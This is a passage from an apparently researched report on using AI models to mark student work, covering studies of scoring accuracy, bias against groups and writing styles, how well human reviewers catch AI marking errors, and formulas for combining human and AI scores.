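| University | Essays | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | All three combined | Average gap in marks (combined) | Quadratic weighted kappa (combined) |
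|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 55% | 62% | 58% | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 48% | 57% | 48% | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Met | 364 | 37% | 34% | 35% | 35% | 8.3 | 0.34 |

These percentages are less impressive when compared with giving every essay a 2:1, which would have matched the official band for 53% of the Cambridge essays and about 36% of the Manchester Met essays. The combined AI marks did ten percentage points better than that at Cambridge and no better at Manchester Met. Even at Manchester Met, the AI tended to give higher marks to the essays with higher official marks, so it wasn't guessing, but it often put essays in the wrong band.

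One reason is that all three models gave marks closer to the middle than the official marks were. If two essays had official marks 10 points apart, the AI's marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. On average, the combined AI mark was 11.6 points above the official mark for essays with official marks below 50, and 11.9 points below it for Firsts.

Even a perfect AI would appear to squeeze marks into a slightly narrower range. Some essays get very high official marks partly because the examiner was generous, so the true scores of these highly marked essays are lower on average. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.70, essays with official marks 10 points apart will have true scores about 7 points apart on average. Corsi and colleagues cite an older study in which the correlation between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units in UK psychology degrees. Even at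 0.47, the true scores would differ by 4.7 points on average, so examiners' errors can explain only part of the squeezing.

The researchers couldn't find a simple cure:

- Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks didn't make any of them more accurate.
- Supplying the university's full rubric didn't help either, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points.
- Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7.
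- Stretching Claude's marks to restore their natural spread increased the average error to 7.6, because it also stretched Claude's mistakes.

The AI's marks also depended more on style. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay, including its length, vocabulary and sentence complexity. The combined AI marks correlated significantly with 20 of them and the official marks with only five. OPRAISE found that the AI gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with complex sentences and a varied vocabulary. But the effects were small, and combining three models removes random variation, which makes correlations easier to detect. At Nottingham, only 14 of the 33 features were more closely related to the AI's marks than to the official marks.

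The University of Cambridge said the researchers suspected that accuracy differed between universities because their ranges of grades differed. In the later analysis, the mix of grades accounted for only about 12% of the gap in average error between Manchester Met and Cambridge. Among essays with official marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The rest of the gap might be due to the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent marking by the examiners. Whatever the cause, a university can't assume that an AI will be as accurate with its own students' essays as it was elsewhere.

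### What a second human mark would have shown

Each essay in the OPRAISE study had only one official mark, so the researchers couldn't measure how closely two examiners would have agreed on it. They instead compared the AI with published figures on agreement between examiners, but those figures vary too much to show whether the AI was as accurate as an examiner.

At Cambridge, GPT-5.4's marks had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the official marks. Whether that makes it more accurate than a single examiner depends on how closely two examiners would agree. If their marks would correlate at only 0.47, the formula above puts GPT-5.4's correlation with the true scores at about 0.98, compared with 0.69 for a single examiner. If they would correlate at 0.93, GPT-5.4's figure drops to 0.70, compared with 0.96 for a single examiner. The result at Manchester Met, where Claude did best with a rank correlation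 of 0.43, is easier to interpret. Even if examiners there would correlate at only 0.47, Claude's correlation with the true scores would be about 0.63, slightly worse than a single examiner's 0.69.

Second marks would also help explain why the AI models agreed more with one another than with people. Quadratic weighted kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models. On 63% of the essays, all three models scored above the official mark or all three scored below it. Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the models' errors were independent. They conclude that the models share errors, which would explain why combining the three didn't reliably beat the best single model.

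However, they count any difference from the official mark as the AI's error. If a tired examiner gave a good essay 52, three accurate models would all mark it higher and seem to have made the same mistake. Corsi and colleagues still found strong correlations between the models' errors after adjusting for the official mark, but the adjustment doesn't solve this problem, because accurate models would still agree about which official marks were too low. The squeezing is better evidence of a shared fault, since it is larger than examiners' errors can explain.

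### Partly correct answers

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) compares both human and AI scoring of short biology answers with an expert's scoring. High-school students explained in Hebrew why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. A biology education expert recorded which of the ten elements of a good explanation listed in the rubric appeared in each of 304 answers. The researchers then counted how many elements a second expert and several AI systems judged differently from the first expert.

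The second expert differed from the first on an average of 0.2 elements per answer for the smoking question and 0.3 for the anaemia question. A smaller language model that the researchers had trained on answers from 669 other students differed on 0.8 and 0.9. GPT-5.2, which saw only ten scored examples for each element, differed on 1.7 and 1.4.

GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on completely correct answers. On answers with four to seven of the ten elements, it differed from the first expert on an average of two to three elements, while the second expert's average difference from the first never exceeded half an element. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and giving it more examples helped somewhat.

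Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of the general-purpose models on the smoking question and by far the least accurate on the anaemia question, although the two questions were similar and had the same rubric. On average, Claude gave anaemia answers that contained none of the ten elements credit for more than five. A school that tested Claude only on the smoking question would have missed this problem.

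The study holds the AI to a high standard, because its two experts probably agreed with each other more than ordinary teachers would. The first expert had developed the rubric, and the two had practised using it together. The AI's errors can also cancel out in a student's total when it wrongly credits some elements and wrongly rejects others. But the errors were concentrated among students who partly understood the topic, and Gurin Schleifer and colleagues point out that these students may benefit most from accurate feedback.

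OPRAISE found the largest errors at the top and bottom of the scale, whereas here they were in the middle, probably because the tasks differ. A biology answer that includes all ten elements is easy to recognise, but no checklist determines whether an essay deserves a 78.

### School essays and newer models

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) compared six models with human raters on two sets of American school essays, 3,352 in all. Two raters had scored each essay, and agreement between the raters, measured by kappa, was 0.72 in both sets. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three generations of Meta's Llama the rubric but no training for the task. No model had a kappa above 0.30 with either rater.

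Part of the problem was that the models used the scale differently from the raters and compressed their scores into a narrow range. Llama 3 ranked essays better than its kappa suggests, with a correlation of up to 0.57 with a rater. Correcting for rater error gives a correlation of about 0.67 with the true scores, but a single rater would reach 0.85. The results are a poor guide to the best current systems because all six models were old or small by late 2026.

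*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested newer models on essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. On a sample of 50 essays, the kappa with human scores was 0.75 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.73 for Claude Opus 5.5. Earlier research had found a kappa of 0.745 between human raters on the full collection of essays. If an AI agrees with a rater as well as a second rater does, the correction for rater error implies that the AI is about as accurate as one rater.

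This is the best result for AI essay scoring among these studies, and the models had no scored examples to learn from. But with only 50 essays, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85, so the model could be clearly worse or clearly better than a human rater. Rangel and Davalos also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the essays in training.

Researchers tested 18 open-weight models, which schools can run on their own computers, on 1,000 essays. The best model, GLM-5.2, had a kappa of only 0.60, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models again squeezed scores into a narrower range, giving an average of 4.0 to essays that human raters had given the top score of 6.

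AI does not always overvalue long essays. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the typical open-weight model. By the raters' standards, the models therefore gave short essays too much credit and long essays too little. OPRAISE found instead that AI was more sensitive to length than examiners were. University assignments often have word limits, so length may reveal less about their quality.

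Rangel and Davalos then tried scoring the essays by length alone. They used 100 human-scored essays to decide how many words should earn each score, and the resulting formula had a kappa of 0.69 with human scores on the remaining essays. That is higher than the kappa for any of the 18 open-weight models without the same kind of adjustment, although the formula doesn't measure the quality of an essay's argument. Combining length with the three best models raised kappa to 0.76.

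Longer school essays often contain more developed arguments, so raters may be right to give them higher scores. But if raters overvalue length, a model that gives it less weight is more accurate than its kappa indicates. Adding length to the formula would then improve agreement with the raters but make the scores less accurate. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the result matters.

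### Maths and writing

In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) report PRMSE for four models that scored answers from the Massachusetts state tests. Each model received the question, the official rubric and sample answers. Some of the researchers work for Colleague AI, an education technology company.

| Model | Maths | Science | Reading comprehension and analysis | Written expression |
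|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

All four models reach the suggested minimum of 0.70 in maths and science, but none does in written expression. GPT-5 was the best model in maths but one of the worst at judging writing, so a school can't choose a model for every subject based on its results in one.

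The maths results may overstate AI's accuracy, because some of the study's questions were multiple-choice and GPT-5's figure covers only 273 of the 332 maths answers. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) used a harder test, a university exam in discrete mathematics with seven open-ended questions, some of which required proofs. The paper compared six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with human graders on about 28 students' work.

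Gemini 3.1 Pro with strict instructions had the highest correlation with the human totals, at 0.58, but there were so few students that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.78. Telling Gemini to be more generous with partial credit reduced its average error in the total from 12.7 points to 8.0. However, its correlation with the human totals fell to 0.34, so it was worse at telling stronger students from weaker ones.

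### Differences between groups of students

An AI can score most students accurately and still be unfair to some of them. Tian and colleagues cite ETS research in which ChatGPT scored Asian American students' writing 1.1 points lower than human raters did on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students. Tian and colleagues don't say which version of ChatGPT the research used.

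Adding 0.9 points to every score would correct for ChatGPT's generally lower scores but leave Asian American students 0.2 points behind on average, equivalent to one in five of them losing a whole point. The comparison only measures the difference between ChatGPT's scores and the raters' scores, so it can't show whether ChatGPT undervalued these students' writing or the raters overvalued it. The disagreement depends partly on who wrote the essay, and a testing programme would need to find out why.

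A problem like this barely changes overall accuracy figures. If the AI in the earlier example, with a PRMSE of 0.80, gave 10% of students scores that were 0.2 points too low, its PRMSE would fall by less than 0.01. To have a good chance of noticing the bias, the programme would need human scores for roughly 90 essays from that group and many more from other students. Even then, the comparison would work only if the human raters didn't share the bias.

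Removing names from essays may not prevent bias. Corsi and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can infer a writer's gender, race or first language from the text, and that bias is strongest when the inference is correct. Human raters can pick up some of the same clues, so the AI should be judged by whether it treats a group worse than the raters it would replace. The ETS figures make this comparison directly, but only for one version of ChatGPT.

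### When an AI repeats the same error

Students can also lose marks because of how they write, whatever group they belong to. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues give the example of an exam taken by 100,000 students, 5,000 of whom write concisely. If one in ten examiners undervalues concise answers, about 500 students lose marks for their style. If a single AI marks every exam and undervalues concise answers too, all 5,000 lose marks. But if every examiner already undervalues concise answers, an AI trained on their marks may do no more harm than they did.

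Random errors partly cancel out over several papers, but a consistent bias adds up. Suppose a different examiner marks each of a student's eight papers, with random errors that have a standard deviation of four marks per paper. The error in the student's total then has a standard deviation of about 11 marks and is as likely to raise the total as to lower it. An AI that takes two marks off each paper because of the student's style makes a smaller error per paper than a typical examiner, but it lowers the total by 16 marks.

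Marking the work again with the same AI is unlikely to correct a wrong mark. When OPRAISE re-marked a sample of essays, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. A different model might not help either if it shares the bias. A second human examiner has at least a chance of disagreeing with the first for independent reasons.

A consistent error is easier to fix once someone has found it. An exam board can correct the AI and rescore every affected script, as OPRAISE did on a small scale when it added 3.9 points to Claude's marks. It would be much harder to trace and undo the separate habits of a thousand examiners.

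## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Full review, in which a person approves or changes every AI score, improves the results only if the reviewer corrects more scores than they spoil. That depends partly on how many errors the AI makes.

### When review improves scores

Suppose an AI gives the wrong score to a share e of the scripts. A reviewer corrects a share c of those wrong scores (the catch rate) and replaces a share f of the right scores with wrong ones (the spoiling rate). Then:

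change in the share of correct scores = e × c − (1 − e) × f

Whether human review improves scores depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors but also changes 5% of its correct scores to wrong ones. If the AI gets 200 of 1,000 scripts wrong, the reviewer corrects 80 scores and spoils 40, so 40 more students end up with the right score. If the AI gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 20 and spoils about 48, so about 28 fewer students end up with the right score. Review helps only when the AI's error rate is above f ÷ (c + f), where c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f is the share of correct scores the reviewer spoils. For this reviewer, the threshold is about 11%.

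The table shows that threshold for other reviewers.

| | Spoils 2% of good scores | Spoils 5% | Spoils 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 20% of errors | 9% | 20% | 33% |
| Catches 40% of errors | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 2% | 6% | 11% |

A reviewer who improves a mediocre engine's scores may make a good engine's scores worse. A programme that upgrades its AI should therefore test its reviewers again, even if they work the same way as before.

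The formula treats every score as simply right or wrong, which can be unfair to reviewers. Suppose an AI is three points off on 10 of 100 scripts and right on the rest. A reviewer moves each wrong score halfway towards the right one and changes nine of the right scores by one point. The number of correct scores falls from 90 to 81, but the average squared error falls from 0.90 to about 0.32 because the reviewer has halved the three-point errors. A programme that worries mainly about large errors might prefer the reviewed scores.

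### Greek teachers and a wrong score

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct, so the fair score was 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the others read that an AI had. The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's score and the fair one.

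| Version | Fair score | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers thought the score came from an AI. That figure adjusts for teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is about 14%.

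When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The confidence interval included an effect as large as the one in the harsh version, so this is weak evidence that the label didn't matter. However, when the researchers analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

The gaps under both labels are more worrying than the difference between them. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of three points, and the average gaps were 46% to 64% of that, even though anyone could work out the fair score from the list. Goulas and colleagues see this as a sign of anchoring, in which a number already on the page pulls a person's own judgment toward it. Anchoring can happen whoever supplied the number. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would appear as a larger gap under the AI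 label. On that reading, automation bias added about 0.3 points to the harsh version's gap, which was already 1.4 points when the score supposedly came from a colleague.

The experiment can't show how much anchoring contributed to the gap, because no group scored the exercise without a suggestion. Some teachers might have given the weak student more than 2 anyway, perhaps to reward effort.

The researchers also tried to explain why teachers deferred to a harsh AI. After grading, teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each perception. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for an estimated 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the perceptions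 overlap and each estimate was calculated separately. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let harsh AI scores stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable.

There are two reasons to doubt this. Teachers rated the grader after grading, so they may have adjusted their opinion to fit the score they had just given. They also rated the human grader's ability above the AI's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made the grader seem more able. In the lenient version, teachers' lower opinions of the AI on all five measures were associated with larger corrections, but the labels still made no clear difference overall.

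The label's effect in the harsh version appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these comparisons are too imprecise to show that the groups differ, but they don't support the hope that teachers who are comfortable with technology will check its output more carefully.

Each teacher judged a single exercise in an online survey, with no real student's grade at stake and an error of exactly three points. Teachers also had a list of correct answers, so they could skip the hardest part of a real review, which is finding the mistake. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity and time pressure could make teachers rely on AI more or judge more independently.

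The team has planned experiments that would fill some of these gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a trial in which some teachers see no suggestion and others see a mixture of right and wrong ones, so it could measure whether teachers catch the wrong suggestions and whether they spoil the right ones. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten scripts with no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh.

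### Reviewers compared with people working alone

An experiment outside education did include people who worked without AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked volunteers to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue samples by judging whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of which had the same mix of cells.

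In the third of a series of experiments, people working alone misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's suggestions without a warning about AI errors misclassified 35% of those samples. Reading a warning first made little difference in this experiment.

Over all 60 samples, the AI was wrong 17% of the time, unwarned people using the AI were wrong about 6.5% of the time, and people working alone about 3%. Reviewers removed most of the AI's errors but still did worse than people who never saw its suggestions. The net-gain formula would count this as a success, because it compares reviewed scores with the AI's own. A school considering replacing human marking with reviewed AI marking also needs to compare the reviewed marks with those its teachers would give unaided.

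The task was so easy that people hardly needed help. Essay raters make many more errors, so a good AI can help them more.

The AI also continued to influence people after the researchers switched it off. Those who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples of that kind, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. If the same thing happens in marking, a board couldn't assume that examiners who have spent weeks reviewing an AI's scores would still judge its work independently.

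### Effort and the kind of mistake

Changing a score usually takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer has to choose a new score and perhaps justify it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

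Workers who had to supply a correction missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so both the catch rate and the spoiling rate in the formula were lower. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but a fuller statistical analysis found no difference.

The researchers deliberately made four of the seven figures that counted towards these results wrong, a far higher error rate than any exam board would accept. Requiring reviewers to justify each change could do real harm when errors are common, but it might even improve the results when errors are rare, because most of the scores a reviewer could change would already be right.

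The workers' success also depended on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI's marking may easily notice a total that doesn't add up but miss a criterion that the AI has misapplied.

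Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no difference, so a good first impression of the AI didn't make people careless. However, each worker checked only ten tables, while an examiner may have to check hundreds of scripts.

People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall despite rejecting more correct figures. This isn't enough evidence for an exam board to start recruiting sceptics, because scepticism helps when more than half the suggestions are wrong, but a sceptic reviewing an accurate scoring engine may mostly replace correct scores with wrong ones.

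### Teachers who revised real AI scores

All three of those studies used planted errors. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, used a real scoring system, built on a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones scored the essays alone, then saw the AI's score, its confidence and an explanation, and could revise their own scores. The table shows average agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, with the scores that experienced teachers had originally given.

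| | Alone | After seeing the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI | 0.73 | |

The trainees improved considerably but remained less accurate than the AI, so a school would have done better to use the AI's scores than the trainees' revised ones. The experienced teachers finished slightly ahead of the AI, but there were only five of them, so their improvement could be due to chance. Some of the improvement in both groups might also have come from looking at the work a second time, since nobody revised their scores without seeing the AI's.

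*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a larger study in a University of Michigan economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each essay met each of about 35 rubric items. The assistants could reverse any judgment, and they reversed 11.3% of them.

To check the system, an expert judged 60 of the essays and agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. If the expert was right and the AI was equally accurate on the essays that the assistants reviewed, about 15% of the AI's judgments on those essays were wrong. Even if every reversal was correct, the assistants would have missed at least a quarter of the errors. Because each judgment was a yes or no, their review made the results more accurate only if more than half of the reversals were correct, and the rate of reversals doesn't show whether they were.

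That rate fell from more than four per essay on the first assignment to fewer than one on the second. The researchers credit clearer rubrics. The two groups of assistants swapped between assignments, so the rate can't have fallen because the same people grew complacent, but the second group may have checked less carefully.

The assistants said the AI tended to be too strict, and several preferred this because they found wrongly withheld credit easier to spot than a fault the AI had missed. The Greek results partly fit that preference, because teachers left smaller gaps after harsh scores than after lenient ones. But harsh scores were also where the AI label made teachers' corrections worse.

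### What careful review costs

Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* shows how these problems look to the staff who review AI marking. It covers a pilot at 38 British colleges and universities, which used Graide and two other educational tools, Keath and TeacherMatic. The findings come from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations, so they are better evidence of what staff experienced than of how accurate the marks were or how long marking took.

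Staff worried about what Jisc calls unintentional steering. AI feedback looks like a complete evaluation, which makes it harder for lecturers to form their own opinion. Jisc says laziness is not the only reason staff check superficially. Institutions adopt AI marking to reduce workload, so staff reasonably expect to be able to trust it to some extent. If they examine every essay and comment closely, there may be little point in using it.

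Reviewing an AI's draft marks and comments carefully may save little time. Suppose a lecturer takes 12 minutes to read an essay and eight to mark it and write comments. With an AI draft, a careful lecturer still reads for 12 minutes, then spends three minutes checking the draft against the essay and three editing it, for a total of 18 minutes instead of 20. A lecturer who skims the essay for three minutes and then approves the draft saves far more time, but only by skipping most of the reading that would reveal a wrong mark.

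The Michigan assistants also saved no time overall, though they wrote more feedback, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157. Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI products, similarly told Times Higher Education that AI may let academics give richer feedback for the same effort. Students may benefit from that, but a university that expected AI to cut its marking costs would be disappointed. Jisc considers formative assessment, which aims to help students improve, the most effective and least risky use of these tools.

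Graide suggests comments that the lecturer has already made on similar work, so the lecturer mainly checks whether the software has applied their earlier judgments correctly. This should make the suggestions easier to check, but it could also spread a lecturer's mistake to every similar answer, and the lecturer might not recognise the mistake.

### What makes reviewers better

Jisc recommends that lecturers read the work and make notes before they see the AI's feedback. To save time, they can note only how well the work succeeds overall and what stands out, and leave the detailed criteria to the AI. This should help because the AI's score can't influence a judgment already written down. Reviewers might still abandon a sound judgment after seeing the AI's score. Parallel scoring avoids that risk by keeping both scores. The direct evidence for making notes first is weak. Graders in the study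 by Xiao and colleagues improved after scoring first, but all of them worked in that order, so the study can't show whether the order mattered.

The evidence on time is a little better, though nobody in these studies assigned reviewers to work quickly or slowly. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy. After they adjusted for other differences, people who spent longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively*, a study of 315 trainee English teachers in Germany and Switzerland that didn't involve AI, found that those who spent more time ranked essays more accurately. Careful people may take longer, so giving reviewers more time wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

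Expertise seems to help when it means knowing the subject and the rubric. Experienced teachers ended up more accurate than trainees in the Chinese study, and the online workers did worst on errors that required an understanding of the rules. Years of practice predict accuracy less reliably. The German and Swiss trainees with more experience assessing texts tended to be slightly less accurate, and the Greek teachers with postgraduate degrees deferred to the harsh AI. This evidence is moderate at best, because the experts and novices also differed in other ways.

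Warnings have the strongest kind of evidence, from randomised experiments, but the results are mixed. Vicente and Matute tested them three times:

- In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 29% of those who read nothing about its accuracy. People who read that 80% of its suggestions were correct misclassified 20%, which was not significantly different from either group.
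- In the second, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut these errors from about 30% to 17%.
- In the third, the same general warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, with error rates of 32% and 35%.

In the first experiment, the warning helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes without making them less accurate on the samples it got right. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so a programme might as well include one that states the AI's error rate. But it shouldn't rely on the warning to make human review effective, especially since none of the participants were marking student work.

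Giving reviewers feedback on their own checking is promising, but these experiments didn't test it. Exam boards could test reviewers with seeds, as they already do with examiners. They would give some seeds a wrong AI score and others the right one, then tell each reviewer which errors they missed and which correct scores they wrongly changed. About 100 planted errors would be enough to measure a catch rate of 40% to within ten percentage points, and 200 correct scores would be enough to measure a 5% rate of wrong changes to within three. The board could then use the formula to decide whether its reviewers were improving the AI's scores, and stop routine review where they weren't.

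## Which ways of combining human and AI scores improve accuracy

In full review, someone who has already seen the AI's score decides the final score. A programme can instead have a rater score the work independently and combine the two scores with a formula, or send only some of the scripts to people. Either approach can produce more accurate scores than the AI alone, even when the AI is more accurate than the rater.

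### When an average beats the better scorer

Averaging an AI's score with a less accurate rater's can improve accuracy if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the AI is always two marks off the true score, the rater is always three marks off, and each is as likely to be too high as too low. Their average is half a mark off when they err in opposite directions and 2.5 marks off, worse than the AI alone, when they err in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, these two cases are equally common, so the mean squared error of the average is 3.25 (the mean of 0.25 and 6.25), compared with 4 for the AI alone.

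Real errors vary in size, but the earlier formula for averaging two unbiased scores covers them too. In terms of typical errors, it is:

error variance of the average = (h² + a² + 2rha) ÷ 4

If a rater's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 3 marks and the AI's is 2, an equally weighted average of their scores has a typical error of about 1.8 marks when their errors are uncorrelated and about 2.2 when the correlation is 0.5. In this example, the AI's score alone is more accurate than the average if the correlation is above 0.25. If the rater's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the AI's, the average is less accurate than the AI alone even when their errors are uncorrelated.

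Even an AI that hasn't learned raters' habits from human scores may make some of the same errors, such as overrating long essays or misinterpreting a vague rubric. Other errors affect only one of them. For example, a tired rater can miss a page, and an AI can misread handwriting that a rater finds easy.

### Choosing the weights

A programme doesn't have to count both scores equally. The rater's best share of the combined score is:

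rater's weight = (a² − rha) ÷ (h² + a² − 2rha)

The table shows the typical error of the combined score for the same rater and AI. The AI alone has a typical error of 2.00.

| Correlation between errors | Equal weights | Best weights | Rater's best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 2.18 | 1.96 | 14% |
| 0.67 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 0% |

With the best weights, adding this rater's score improves on the AI alone until the correlation between their errors reaches about two-thirds, although the gain is tiny well before then. A programme will rarely know this correlation precisely, so giving the rater a modest weight is safer than weighting the two scores equally. A 25% weight for the rater produces a typical error of 1.68 if the errors are unrelated and 1.98 if their correlation is 0.5.

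An exam board can also test a set of weights without estimating any correlations. It could have a panel of ten raters independently mark a few hundred scripts and use their average as a stand-in for the true score. An ordinary examiner and the AI would mark the same scripts, and the board would check whether the weighted combination of their scores came closer to the panel's average than the AI's score alone. The test can't detect a bias that the examiner shares with the whole panel.

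In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two trained raters and seven AI models scored 120 essays by 30 American college students learning Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall, but combining them with AI scores improved reliability. Adding almost any rater improves reliability, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, so the result doesn't show that an AI adds as much as another person would. The models, which included ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

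The AI's score can also count for less as human judgments accumulate. In comparative judgment, an AI can predict each essay's score from its text, and a statistical model can use that prediction as a starting estimate. Each human comparison then adjusts the estimate, so the AI's prediction matters most for essays with few comparisons. *Opportunities of natural language processing for comparative judgment assessment of essays* (De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which this method needed 15% to 41% fewer human judgments to reach a reliability of 0.70. An assessment that normally needs 12 comparisons per essay would need between 7 and 10.

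When a test has many short questions, a statistical model can allow for AI errors in estimating a student's overall ability. *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* (Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues, 2025) uses answers scored by both people and an AI to estimate how often the AI makes each kind of mistake on each question. Suppose the AI rejects 10% of the answers that people would accept and accepts 5% of those they would reject. A student with a 60% chance of writing an acceptable answer then has a 56% chance of getting credit from the AI (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05). The model accounts for these error rates, so it doesn't treat a lost mark as proof of a wrong answer.

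Bengs and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on reading questions from PISA 2012, an international study of 15-year-olds. The method reduced the effect of AI errors on the ability estimates. However, it treats the human score as correct, so it can't remove the raters' mistakes, and it offers little help with a single-essay exam.

### Biases that add up or cancel out

The averaging formula assumes that neither the rater nor the AI is consistently too generous or too harsh. If either is, an equally weighted average has a bias halfway between theirs. A rater who is one mark too generous and an AI that is one mark too harsh have an unbiased average. If both are one mark too harsh, the average is also one mark too harsh, and changing the weights won't fix it.

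Xiao's *New Publication* summarises a 2026 study by Xiao, Richard Patz and Mark Wilson (a different Xiao from the one who led the study of Chinese students' essays). The study found that when people and machines shared the scoring, the main source of error was systematic bias rather than random inconsistency in the machine's scores. Combining human and machine scores improved reliability most when the two had opposite biases. The estimates also became more stable when more of the raters and machines scored the same responses.

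These findings appear to come from simulated data, because the summary describes how well the method recovered students' underlying proficiency, which researchers can check only if they know the true values. The team also applied the findings to a real mathematics assessment, where linking the scores for written answers to the multiple-choice questions helped keep the scale stable when few responses had more than one score. The mathematics data can't confirm the findings about bias in the same way, because those students' true proficiency is unknown.

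An exam board shouldn't choose a harsh AI to offset its generous examiners. If the board knows about both biases, it can correct each one directly. Otherwise, a new AI model or group of examiners could leave both biased in the same direction. Biases that cancel on average may also still affect individual students. For example, if the AI is harsh on concise essays and examiners are generous with untidy ones, a student who writes concisely and neatly would be scored too low.

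A similar problem arises when AI marks bunch in the middle, as they did in the OPRAISE study. If a lecturer correctly gives an essay 45 and the AI gives it 57, the average is 51, which raises the essay from a third to a lower second.

### Comparing the arrangements

In her paper for Ofqual, Williamson lists the trade-offs of five ways to use AI in marking. The table gives the main ones.

| Arrangement | Trade-offs |
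|---|---|
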